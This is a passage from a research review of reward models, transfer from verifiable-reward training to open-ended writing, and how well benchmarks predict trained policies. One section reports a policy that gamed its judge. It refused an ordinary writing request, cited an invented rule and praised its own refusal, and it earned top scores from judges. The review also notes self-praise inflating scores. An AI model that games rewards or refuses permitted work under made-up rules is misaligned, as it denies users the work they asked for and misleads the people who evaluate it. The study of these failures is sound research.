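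POLAR picks the response people prefer in 85.5% of creative-writing comparisons, against 57.9% for the best of five established reward models. But the test has the same form as POLAR's second training stage, in which the model is given the top-ranked response as a reference and must choose between the second and the third. Dou and colleagues also gave the established models the reference where that helped them, but those models had never been trained to use one. When the researchers skipped the first stage, which uses millions of synthetic pairs, and trained only on the human rankings, accuracy on these comparisons stayed competitive. POLAR's high accuracy therefore depends heavily on the human rankings and the reference, and perhaps little on the synthetic pairs.

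The first stage mattered more when the reward model trained a policy. Dou and colleagues used several 7-billion-parameter reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy and tested it on 20 benchmarks. An ordinary reward model, fitted to the human rankings without a reference, raised the policy's average score from 56.5 to 59.7. Adding the reference raised it to 60.8, and adding the first stage as well raised it to 63.2. In the "general tasks" category, the reference made almost no difference (31.1 either way), while the first stage raised the score to 37.4.

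The underdetermination argument suggests why authorship pairs help where arithmetic pairs have not. Two language models answering the same request differ in tone, structure, length and accuracy, so training on their responses exposes the reward model to many of the differences that readers care about, whereas a corrupted product differs from the correct one only in a digit. However, the authorship pairs don't indicate which response is better. Dou and colleagues point out that any standard of quality has an opposite that reverses the ranking, and their first stage is deliberately neutral between the two. The method uses human rankings and the reference response to choose between them, so it still depends on somebody who can recognise good writing.

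## What policies trained on checkable answers gain in open-ended conversation

Policy transfer occurs when a policy trained only on problems with known answers also gets better at open-ended tasks, such as writing emails. Developers run a rough test of this whenever they use RLVR, in which a checker supplies the reward. The results are hard to interpret because the usual alternative, reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to human preferences, changes the prompts as well as the reward. If the policy trained on human preferences converses better, either change could be the reason. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) vary the prompts and the reward separately.

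### One recipe, different prompts and rewards

Yin and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on text but not trained in conversation. In every run, the policy made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts with the same optimiser. The prompts were either competition mathematics, questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering) that each have a reference answer, or chat requests from UltraFeedback, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

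The reward came from a verifier or a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The verifier was a program for mathematics and a small language model for the multi-subject questions, where it compared the final answer with the reference. Skywork-Reward-V2's developers trained it on general preferences, not on closed tasks, so the study doesn't directly test whether reward models trained on closed tasks generalise to open-ended text.

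The language model Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the open-ended tests. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of 805 instructions on which the judge preferred the policy's response to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for response length. Arena-Hard similarly compares the policy's responses with an older GPT-4's on 500 other prompts. The last column shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems.

| Prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MATH500 |
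|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 4.3 | 26.5 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 29.9 | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 34.3 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| Multi-subject | Verifier | 35.1 | 65.9 | 77.6 |
| Multi-subject | Reward model | 47.8 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 61.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the policy's AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, although the policy never trained on conversations. This was 45% of the gain from training on chat prompts with the reward model. On Arena-Hard, the gain from mathematics was 71% of the gain from chat. All five runs improved by similar amounts on MATH500, including the one trained on chat without reference answers.

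The gain from mathematics then levels off. The AlpacaEval score was 27.2 after five passes through the prompts, 29.7 after ten and 29.9 after fifteen, while the chat run rose from 45.1 to 61.2 over its last five passes. The multi-subject run with a verifier was still improving slowly at the end, so it is less clear where it would level off. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with the same verifier on 46 times as many questions of this kind, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Its training recipe wasn't matched to the others, so this isn't a clean test of scale, but the result gives no sign that more checkable questions would close the gap.

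Length and formatting explain little of that gap. When Arena-Hard scores are adjusted for both, the chat run still leads mathematics with a verifier by 77.0 to 62.8. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but also ranked the chat run first. On AlpacaEval, mathematics with a verifier scored 8.9, multi-subject questions with a verifier 11.4, and chat with the reward model 21.9. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 32.8, 32.9 and 40.5, in the same order. Gemini did not rescore the untrained model, so its scores confirm the chat run's lead but not the size of the rise from 4.3.

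Both judges and the reward model are language models, so if they share preferences that people lack, this would inflate the chat run's score. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found signs of a related problem when they trained policies on chat with an earlier Skywork reward model. Self-praise, such as "Here is a comprehensive response", increased by 11 percentage points in one policy and 22 in another. The score for the run trained on mathematics with a verifier is less likely to be inflated in this way, since nothing in that training rewarded pleasing a judge. Bhaskar and colleagues also had people rank responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, but none of the ranked models had trained on mathematics alone.

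### Learning to answer at all

A raw pretrained model continues text, so it often fails to answer a request and then stop. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the model's responses reached the 4,096-token limit before training on mathematics with a verifier, and 3.2% did afterwards. Judges presumably mark down responses that never end, whatever their content, and a policy can learn to stop from mathematics problems about as well as from chat.

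The programming scores fit this explanation. After one pass through the mathematics prompts, the policy solved 7.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, down from 58.5% before training. After five passes it solved 81.1%. The mathematics prompts contain almost no programming, and Yin and colleagues attribute the early swings mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format. They argue that the gains on MATH500 reflect better reasoning, because few errors were due to format even before training. But they count degenerate outputs, such as endless repetition, as reasoning errors, so their breakdown can't fully separate better reasoning from learning to end a response properly.

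Learning to answer takes more than learning a format. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a raw Llama model to imitate 6,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 1.7 to 26.8. When the same base model imitated 5,000 ordinary chat conversations, it scored 2.6. Imitation evidently helps only if the examples are good enough, whereas reinforcement learning can start from the good answers the policy already produces.

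If most of the rise comes from learning to answer, a policy that can already converse should gain much less from training on mathematics. The table gives AlpacaEval scores for two raw models and three that could already converse. The studies used different judges, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Starting policy | Study | Before | Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
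| Qwen3-4B, raw | Yin and colleagues | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, raw | Yin and colleagues | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, developer's chat version | Yin and colleagues | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after imitating Gemini | Bhaskar and colleagues | 26.8 | 25.3 | 46.7 |
| The same, reasoning before it answers | Bhaskar and colleagues | 29.7 | 28.5 | 52.3 |

Training on mathematics raised the two raw models' scores by more than 20 points and the other three models' scores by almost nothing, while chat training helped all five. Both raw models are Qwen and the others are Llama, so a difference between the two families could contribute to this gap. Still, the explanation predicts this pattern, and the pattern matters in practice because a developer with a working chat model is starting from a model like those in the last three rows.

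The choice of baseline also reconciles findings that seem to conflict. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that reasoning learned through RLVR doesn't generalise well to open-ended tasks, partly because public models trained on mathematics did poorly on chat tests. One of these, SimpleRL-Zoo, was trained from the raw version of Qwen2.5-7B. Its AlpacaEval score of 35.4 is slightly below the 37.1 of the developer's own chat version but far above the raw model's 4.5. Whether mathematics training counts as a success here depends on which of these models is the baseline.

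*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise in a raw 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with a verifier raised the model's average score on five open-ended benchmarks from 9.6 to 22.6, whereas training with random rewards on open-ended prompts raised it only to 11.0.

The most optimistic evidence comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained a raw 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a correctness reward, and its average on four tests that need little reasoning rose from 45.7 to 53.2. About 60% of that gain came from CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, where accuracy rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. The starting score is so low for a model of that size that the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form.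 On IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys checkable instructions such as avoiding commas, the score rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. All four tests measure accuracy, not the quality of the model's writing.

Huan and colleagues provide firmer evidence that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's existing abilities than imitation does. When the same base model instead learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the mathematics problems, its average on the four tests fell to 21.1 or 29.0, depending on the type of solution. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and token probabilities less, which may be why it did less harm.

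### A reward that ignores style

Learning to answer explains the rise but not why it stops so far below the chat run. One reason is that a verifier gives a dull correct solution and a charming correct solution the same reward. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, work out what this does to a policy's style in an idealised model. Suppose that the policy first picks a style $s$ for problem $x$ and then reasons in that style, and let $\mu(s,x)$ be the probability that it reaches the right answer. The best policy under an answer-only reward then uses each style with probability

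$$\pi^*(s \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)\,\big[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu(s,x)\big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point.

For example, a policy might at first use a plain style and a playful style equally often, and reach the right answer 80% of the time in the plain style and 40% in the playful one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the brackets are about 6.11 and 3.56, so the plain style's share rises from 50% to 63%. If both styles were right equally often, their shares would stay at 50%, however much readers preferred one. The verifier can therefore change a policy's style, but only towards styles that are more often correct.

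The measured effect is small. Oh and colleagues trained a model on school arithmetic problems, using a verifier to check its answers. The model's accuracy on these problems rose from 83.5% to 86.1%, while its score for staying in character during role-play fell from 3.19 to 3.06.

Closed training can also undo some of the gains from open-ended training. Yin and colleagues gave the chat-trained policy a second stage of training on mathematics with a verifier. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, though its Arena-Hard score held steady. A second stage on multi-subject questions did almost no damage on either test, which suggests that the drop was partly due to the narrowness of the mathematics prompts.

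### Prompts that leave no room for better writing

Replacing the verifier with a reward model that reflects people's preferences hardly fixes the problem on mathematics prompts, so the verifier's insensitivity to those preferences is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The change adds 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with mathematics prompts, compared with 12.7 with multi-subject questions.

Broader questions and the reward model seem to help more together than separately. Compared with training on mathematics with a verifier, broader questions alone add 5.2 points and the reward model alone adds 4.4. If these gains simply added up, making both changes would give a score of 39.5, but the score was 47.8. Most of these figures come from single runs. Yin and colleagues trained only one configuration twice, a mixture of mathematics and chat, and its scores differed by 1.5 points, so the extra 8.3 points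 are probably more than noise.

Their explanation is that a reward model can train a policy to write well only when the prompts allow responses to differ in more than the final answer. Two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in quality, while two explanations of an economic concept can differ in clarity, emphasis and choice of example. This limits what reward transfer could achieve by itself, since even a reward model that judged essays perfectly would do little to improve the writing of a policy trained only on multiplication problems.

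A result from Oh and colleagues suggests that changing the prompts can help even when the reward stays closed. They repeated the arithmetic training but began each prompt with a randomly chosen persona for the model to adopt. The verifier still checked only the final number. This time the role-play score rose to 3.41, above its starting value, and arithmetic accuracy was as good as with ordinary training. Staying in character did not affect the reward, so the gain presumably came from practice at solving problems as many different personas. Role-play is only one part of open-ended writing, but other studies of policy transfer could easily copy this change.

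These policies have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and larger policies might carry over planning habits that small ones don't acquire. Yin and colleagues did not let theirs reason at length before answering. The policy in the last row of the second table did reason first, but its result was not encouraging.

### Open requests as multiple-choice questions

The first table does not include chat prompts with a verifier, because a chat request has no reference answer to check against. Two groups have tried to give the verifier something it can check.

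Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, train a policy on existing preference data, where each request has a chosen and a rejected response. The policy reads the request and both responses in random order, writes out its reasoning and answers A or B, and a program checks the letter. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their J1 judges in much the same way, but Zhang, Ding and colleagues aim to improve the policy's own responses, on the theory that learning to tell good responses from bad ones helps it write better ones.

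Training only on these questions, which require a one-letter answer, unsurprisingly made the policy's responses much shorter. Zhang and colleagues therefore added ordinary reward-model training on a 5% sample of prompts, with a weight of 0.1.

Training on this mixture gave higher average scores over seven open-ended benchmarks than training on a reward model alone, with the same number of examples and the same computing budget. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.76 with the mixture and 37.47 with the reward model alone, a gain of 3.29 points. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 2.30 points. A 14-billion-parameter chat model without built-in reasoning gained only 0.50, and its AlpacaEval score fell by nearly three points.

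The two methods also used different data in these comparisons, since the mixture learned from about 20,000 labelled pairs and the baseline did not. When both used requests from the same collection, the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 1.75 points instead of 3.29. The labels alone don't seem to explain the gains, because a policy trained directly to prefer the chosen responses averaged only 33.77. But the main comparisons don't include a policy trained on the small reward-model component alone, so they don't show how much the multiple-choice questions add.

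The program verifies only that the policy's answer matches a recorded preference. If the person or model that labelled the pair had poor taste, the "correct" letter is wrong, and checking the letter can't reveal the error. The policy also doesn't write a response to the user's request when it answers these questions, so the verifiable part of the reward doesn't measure its writing. The reward model has to do that, and response length collapsed without it.

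### Keyword and style checks from a reference

Jiang and colleagues have the policy write free-form responses and make those responses checkable. For each request, GPT-4o-mini writes reference responses, lists the key points that an answer must cover, and picks out short keywords for each point. The keywords make up about 15% of a reference. GPT-4o-mini also writes small Python programs that check properties such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score from the keywords and a style score from the programs, so training needs no reward model.

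For one key point, let $K_z$ be the sequence of keywords in the reference and $K_y$ the sequence of the same keywords as they appear in the policy's response. The content score is

$$\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of } K_z \text{ and } K_y}{\max(\text{length of } K_z,\ \text{length of } K_y)}$$

A common subsequence is a list of keywords that occur in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. Suppose a reference on preparing for a trip mentions "passport, visa, insurance, vaccinations". A response that mentions "visa, passport, insurance" has at most two keywords in the right order, so it scores 2/4, or 0.5. A response that lists all four in order and then repeats them contains eight keywords, so it scores 4/8, also 0.5.

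That penalty for repetition was essential. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in a response, the policy wrote very long responses to include as many as possible. It averaged 17.8 over the five open-ended benchmarks, compared with 31.1 under the full method. The policy over-optimised this reward even though it contained no learned scorer.

With the ordering rule in place, the method did better than Skywork-Reward-V2 on the same 10,000 prompts, by 31.1 to 28.8 for a raw 3-billion-parameter model and by 39.8 to 37.3 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The method's reward is made of explicit checks, and for the smaller model, over 70% of the advantage came from IFEval and FollowBench, which also use explicit checks to test whether responses obey specific constraints. The advantage was only 1.3 points on AlpacaEval and 1.6 on Arena-Hard, where a judge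 compares whole responses.

The keyword score also doesn't measure what a response claims about its keywords. "You need neither a passport nor a visa, and insurance and vaccinations are a waste of money" would earn full marks for content. Policies probably don't drift towards such sentences, since their pretraining makes sensible ones more likely, but the reward doesn't discourage them. But an answer that makes a better point than the references do, in words they don't contain, scores worse than a competent paraphrase. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by using three references and taking the best match for each key point, which raised the average by 0.4 points. However, all three references come from the same language model, so responses are still judged against that model's answers.

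## What accuracy on closed tasks cannot measure

Developers use closed tasks both to train and to test reward models, since a program can supply the labels. If a reward model picks the correct answer in 95% of the answer pairs in a closed test, that score doesn't show whether it can tell a good story from a merely competent one, or what would happen to a policy trained against it for a thousand steps. There is strong evidence that accuracy can mislead about how trained policies turn out, but the evidence that it can mislead about a reward model's taste in writing is weaker than it first looks, partly because human labels are noisy.

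### Two competent stories

The most direct test of taste is WritingPreferenceBench, from *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,800 pairs of creative writing responses in English and Chinese. The researchers wanted pairs in which neither response has an obvious fault. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt, and an automatic screen discarded about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (fit to publish). The benchmark includes a pair if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ too much.

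This validation is weaker than it sounds. When three people each prefer one of two responses, at least two must agree, so the first requirement mainly removes ties. The length matching also seems loose, because the standard deviation of length is three times as large for the preferred English responses as for the rejected ones.

The table gives each reward model's accuracy in percent. The generative models, from the RM-R1 family, write out their reasoning before choosing.

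| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | Scalar, for mathematics | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

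The eight scalar results average 52.7%, which Ying and colleagues describe as statistically indistinguishable from chance. But one model scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, which is more than eight standard errors above 50%.

AceMath's row is close to a direct test of reward transfer, because it shows how often a reward model built for mathematics agrees with human labels on creative writing. With only 600 pairs, its 53.5% accuracy in Chinese is hard to distinguish from guessing. Its English result may be a copying error, because the paper gives AceMath and the much larger Skywork-Gemma identical English scores in seven of the eight genres. The two Skywork models, built for general preferences, also stayed close to chance (about 53% and 49% averaged over the two languages), so AceMath's result doesn't show that mathematical training is the cause.

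The researchers attribute the generative models' success to their written reasoning. Their abstract gives those models' accuracy as 81.8%, but that figure comes from one model in one language. The six generative results average 64.6%, and another 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored only 56.8% in English. *RMGAP* (2026), another benchmark of varied preferences, provides evidence against the researchers' explanation. A scalar Skywork model scored slightly higher on writing than on reasoning (67.7% against 65.9%), while a generative verifier scored lower on writing (62.4% against 65.7%). Written reasoning may help with taste, but these results don't establish that it does.

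*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models as zero-shot judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. The judges averaged about 58% accuracy, and giving them written criteria made almost no difference. Some of their errors had more to do with the order of the responses than with taste. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.4%, but in 62% of the pairs it chose the same position after the researchers swapped the two responses. Each of those pairs counts as half right, so it must have been right about 72% of the time on the remaining 38%.

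The same judges also did badly on a closed task when they had no answer key. They had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning ended in the correct answer, and they were right 55% of the time without the key and 82% with it. Like the labeller that Zeng and colleagues tested, they seem to rely heavily on an answer key, which stories don't have.

A reward model needs taste to improve competent drafts, and a closed test can't show whether it has any. One can object that WritingPreferenceBench deliberately removes the differences that settle many real comparisons, and a reward model may not need taste if it only has to keep errors out of a chatbot's answers.

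### Everyday choices

A test of correctness may also exaggerate the differences between reward models. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested seven reward models on votes from LMArena, a website where users compare two language models' answers, using only creative and everyday requests that don't call for technical accuracy. The models scored between 60.0% and 68.7% on these votes, while their scores on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that mainly tests correctness, range from 59.0% to 84.1%.

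One of the models scores 12.8 points lower than another on RewardBench 2 but 0.2 points higher on the everyday votes. The benchmark would not help a developer choose between them for a writing assistant.

Across all seven models, however, RewardBench 2 is more informative than the narrow range suggests. Its top model also ranks first on everyday votes, and its next two tie for second. Only the bottom three are in reverse order. The two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.82, though seven models are too few for a precise estimate. Models that score higher on the benchmark seem to be better for everyday requests, but the differences between them are much smaller there than on the benchmark.

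### Labels that disagree

Nobody dissents from 37 × 46 = 1,702, but people often disagree about which of two answers is better. This disagreement limits the score of even a perfect reward model. Let $q$ be the share of individual labels that match the majority's choice, and let $a$ be the share of pairs on which the reward model picks the majority's choice. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reward model's measured accuracy against individual labels is

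$$qa + (1-q)(1-a) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,a$$

The first term covers pairs where the labeller and the model both agree with the majority, and the second covers pairs where both disagree with it. If $q$ is 0.75, the sum is $0.25 + 0.5a$. A reward model that always predicts the majority's choice scores 75%, and one that guesses scores 50%. Under these assumptions, the best of the seven models, which scored 68.7%, would have picked the majority's choice 87% of the time.

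The formula also halves the differences between models. If the seven models were as good at predicting majorities as they are at RewardBench 2, their 25-point spread would shrink to about 13 points. The observed spread is about 9 points, so disagreement among people could explain much of the narrowing even if the models don't lack taste. These figures are only a rough guide because the independence assumption is doubtful. Pairs that divide people are probably harder for models too.

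Jia and colleagues note that no model passed 70% and connect this with earlier findings that agreement between human labellers peaks at 70 to 80%. If agreement means how often two labellers choose the same response, a model's maximum possible accuracy can be higher than the agreement rate. Suppose two labellers agree 70% of the time. If labellers are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect predictor of the majority also scores 70%. But if labellers split in the same proportion on every pair, that split must be about 82 to 18, and the perfect predictor scores 82%. The best reward model may therefore be near its limit or well below it. Collecting several labels for each pair would show which.

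The disagreement in the LMArena votes seems to be more than carelessness. Two annotators looked at 50 of the pairs and judged both responses acceptable in over 92% of them. GPT-4o also suggested criteria that could justify each possible choice. When all the criteria were sorted into two groups by similarity, the groups were unrelated to whether the criteria belonged to winning responses. Some users preferred long, detailed answers while others preferred short ones, so a criterion that explained one person's choice could count against another's.

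Comparing two responses is much more like a closed task when the criterion is fixed in advance. Jia and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model that reads the criterion along with the two responses. On unfamiliar topics, it picked the response that fitted the criterion 97.0% of the time, while the same base model trained on the votes without criteria reached 64.6%.

This partly supports closed tests, because it suggests that much of what seems unmeasurable in open text seems so only because the standard is unstated. But GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading both responses, so the test measures how well a model matches a description to a text, not how well it predicts a reader's judgement. Someone also has to choose the standard, and that choice can greatly change the results. Ranking 12 language models by depth of analysis and then by concision produced nearly opposite orders.

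### Why accurate scorers can train bad policies

Test pairs come from a fixed collection, but a policy in training keeps producing new text and moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. An error that is very rare in the test pairs can therefore become common during training.

Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trick that makes the reward model score it above any response without the trick, and the model ranks all other pairs correctly. About 0.2% of random pairs include a response with the trick, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. Yet if a developer samples 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response contains the trick 63% of the time.

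Reinforcement learning can concentrate on the trick even more. Developers often penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a strength $\beta$. The best policy under that penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If a response that uses the trick scores one point higher than an ordinary response and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of using the trick by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Its share of responses rises from 0.1% to about 96%. More test pairs from the original policy would hardly reveal the problem, because the trick would be just as rare in them.

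### Simulated readers

Measuring this effect with people would require fresh human judgements at every stage of training. In 2022, Gao and colleagues introduced a cheaper set-up that replaces human readers with a strong scorer, called the gold scorer. The gold scorer labels the pairs that train a smaller reward model. The smaller model's scores are used to train a policy, and the gold scorer then grades the policy's responses. Over-optimisation is occurring when the smaller model's scores keep rising while the gold scores fall.

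*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this set-up on general requests, with the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold scorer. The researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave only a score, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers measured agreement with the gold scorer on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

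All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges over-optimised. Most eventually scored close to 9 with their own judge while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. On fixed responses, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold scorer slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (87.8 against 85.9), but only the policy trained with the smaller judge kept high gold scores.

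The researchers then read the successful policy's responses. When a user asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, cited an invented rule against such requests, and praised its own refusal. All 100 responses the researchers inspected followed this strategy. The gold scorer still rewarded the strategy after the researchers rewrote the instructions to warn against it.

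The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 gave the policy 89.6%, above the 85.2% of Google's Gemini 2.5. The policy, a small model, had learned to avoid writing, but a reader who saw only these scores would conclude that it had become an excellent writer.

### Reasoning judges in a second simulation

A creative-writing simulation at first seems to contradict these results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold scorer on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as better. The scorer agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. They used its labels to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then trained policies on new pairs of stories ranked by the judges.

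Judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size than judges that gave only a verdict, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the verdict-only judges trained policies with a higher peak rating from the gold scorer. Training raised one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2% accuracy, but the policy it then trained peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501, while a policy trained by the original judge finished at 542. In a separate test, judges taken from partway through training sometimes produced better policies than the finished judge.

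The two studies also trained their reasoning judges differently. Liu and colleagues first had their judges imitate the gold scorer's written reasoning. When they skipped this stage, the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement hardly changed (85.1 instead of 85.9), but the policies trained against it over-optimised like the others. Raychev and colleagues could not include this stage because their gold scorer gives only a verdict. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't seem to protect a policy, and the one kind that appeared to protect it taught it to deceive the gold scorer.

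### Whether a gold scorer is a closed test

A gold scorer has most of the properties of an answer key. It can grade any response, it costs little to use, and no other labeller contradicts it. It also determines which response is better, but only within the simulation. The stricter definition of a closed task requires the rule to determine what "better" means for that task. Under that definition, imitating the gold scorer is a closed task, but writing well is still an open one.

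Failure in such a simulation is therefore more informative than success. If a policy's gold score falls while its training reward rises, the smaller judge has failed under favourable conditions, since its labels came from the same scorer that graded the policy. Real readers are less consistent and would probably be harder to imitate. If the gold score rises, someone has to read the text to find out whether the writing improved or the policy exploited a weakness in the gold scorer.

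A gold scorer can also be reliable on one kind of text and nearly useless on another. According to *StoryAlign* (2026), one widely used automatic method for evaluating stories judges 94% of pairs correctly when language models wrote both stories, but only 54% when a person wrote one of them. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold scorer on human stories and then used it on stories by language models. They caution that its agreement with Reddit votes doesn't establish that it is reliable on the models' stories, and a limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

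### What exact labels make possible

Closed tests can still measure accuracy more precisely than human votes. Measuring an accuracy of about 70% to within one percentage point takes roughly 8,000 pairs. A program can produce that many arithmetic pairs almost instantly, while the 600 Chinese pairs in WritingPreferenceBench give a margin of about four points. Disagreement between annotators further increases the number of pairs needed. If individual labels match the majority 75% of the time, the measured difference between two reward models halves, and detecting it takes about four times as many pairs.

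Exact labels can also catch errors that people miss. A reader comparing two long explanations of a mortgage may prefer the clearer one without noticing that it compounds the interest wrongly. Collecting more votes won't correct the label if most readers overlook the same mistake. A program that recalculates the interest will find the mistake however well the explanation reads.

Closed tests can also train a policy against the judge instead of using fixed pairs. Bou and colleagues did this on tasks with answer keys, so they could detect the weakness of small judges by counting correct answers, without a simulated reader. A similar experiment is a sensible first check on any reward-learning method, because a method that leads to over-optimisation on multiplication is unlikely to be safe on essays. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a policy that can output only a number cannot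 flatter its judge or justify a refusal.

### Benchmarks that predict trained policies

Even if accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy, it might predict one on average. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found that RewardBench 2 scores strongly predict how well the models do in best-of-n selection. This is a relatively easy case, because the responses come from a policy that doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, they found that results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same family of language models. They also cite work showing that the spread of a reward model's scores matters, since a policy learns little from responses with nearly equal rewards, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

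A benchmark seems to predict performance better when it matches the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares policies trained with 17 reward models. The reward models' scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' later performance, while their scores on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained over 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that a benchmark built around individual users' preferences predicts downstream results better than other benchmarks. Neither comparison uses arithmetic, but if a general benchmark can predict so little, a multiplication test is unlikely to predict how well a policy will write.

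A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasoning. In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of generative reward models on a preference benchmark correlated only weakly (0.37) with the quality of the policies they trained. A stricter score that also considers whether the written reasoning is sound correlated at 0.95. Part of this difference may be statistical, because the accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range can weaken a correlation. The stricter score could still be useful, since developers often have to choose among reward models with such similar accuracies.

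In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to keep exact labels while testing reward models on real writing tasks. They have a language model answer a writing request with five requirements, then versions with one, two, three and four of those requirements removed. Responses to the shorter versions should satisfy less of the original request, so the five responses have a known order. Human annotators recovered the whole order 79% of the time. The reward model that came first in both of Jia and colleagues' comparisons did so 33% of the time.

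Ren and colleagues also report that scores on this test agree with results after reinforcement learning. They compared only three reward models, so the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The test measures only the number of requirements a text meets, so it ranks a dull story that meets all five above a moving one that meets four.

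## An experiment that would show transfer

No published study appears to have trained a reward model only on synthetic arithmetic pairs and then tested it against people's preferences over open-ended text. The nearest studies trained on broader mathematics, code or logic, and most lacked the controls to show what caused any gains. The design below is a proposal for the missing experiment, and the results in its worked examples are invented. Like the testbed of Clymer and colleagues, it measures how much training on one kind of text improves performance on another.

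### Five versions of one judge

The experiment compares five versions of one language model. Each is a generative judge that reads a request and two responses, in both orders, and answers A or B. A scalar reward model would have no untrained baseline, because it needs a new output layer whose scores are meaningless before training.

| Version | Training pairs | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
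| Base | None | The model could already judge open text |
| Arithmetic | Correct and incorrect products | None: this is the version under test |
| Shuffled | The same pairs, with the "better" answer chosen by coin toss | Any training of this kind helps, whatever the labels |
| Format | Two correct products, only one laid out as requested | The judge only learned to attend to format |
| Human | People's preferences over open-ended text | A failure is due to the model or the training method |

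The four trained versions get the same number of pairs and the same settings. In the shuffled version, the program labels a pair by a new coin toss each time it comes up, so the judge has no fixed labels to memorise.

The base judge should get a carefully written prompt, a few worked examples and room to reason. Otherwise, any improvement from arithmetic training might only make up for a bad prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reported gains from reinforcement learning should at least beat good prompting of the original model, which requires no training.

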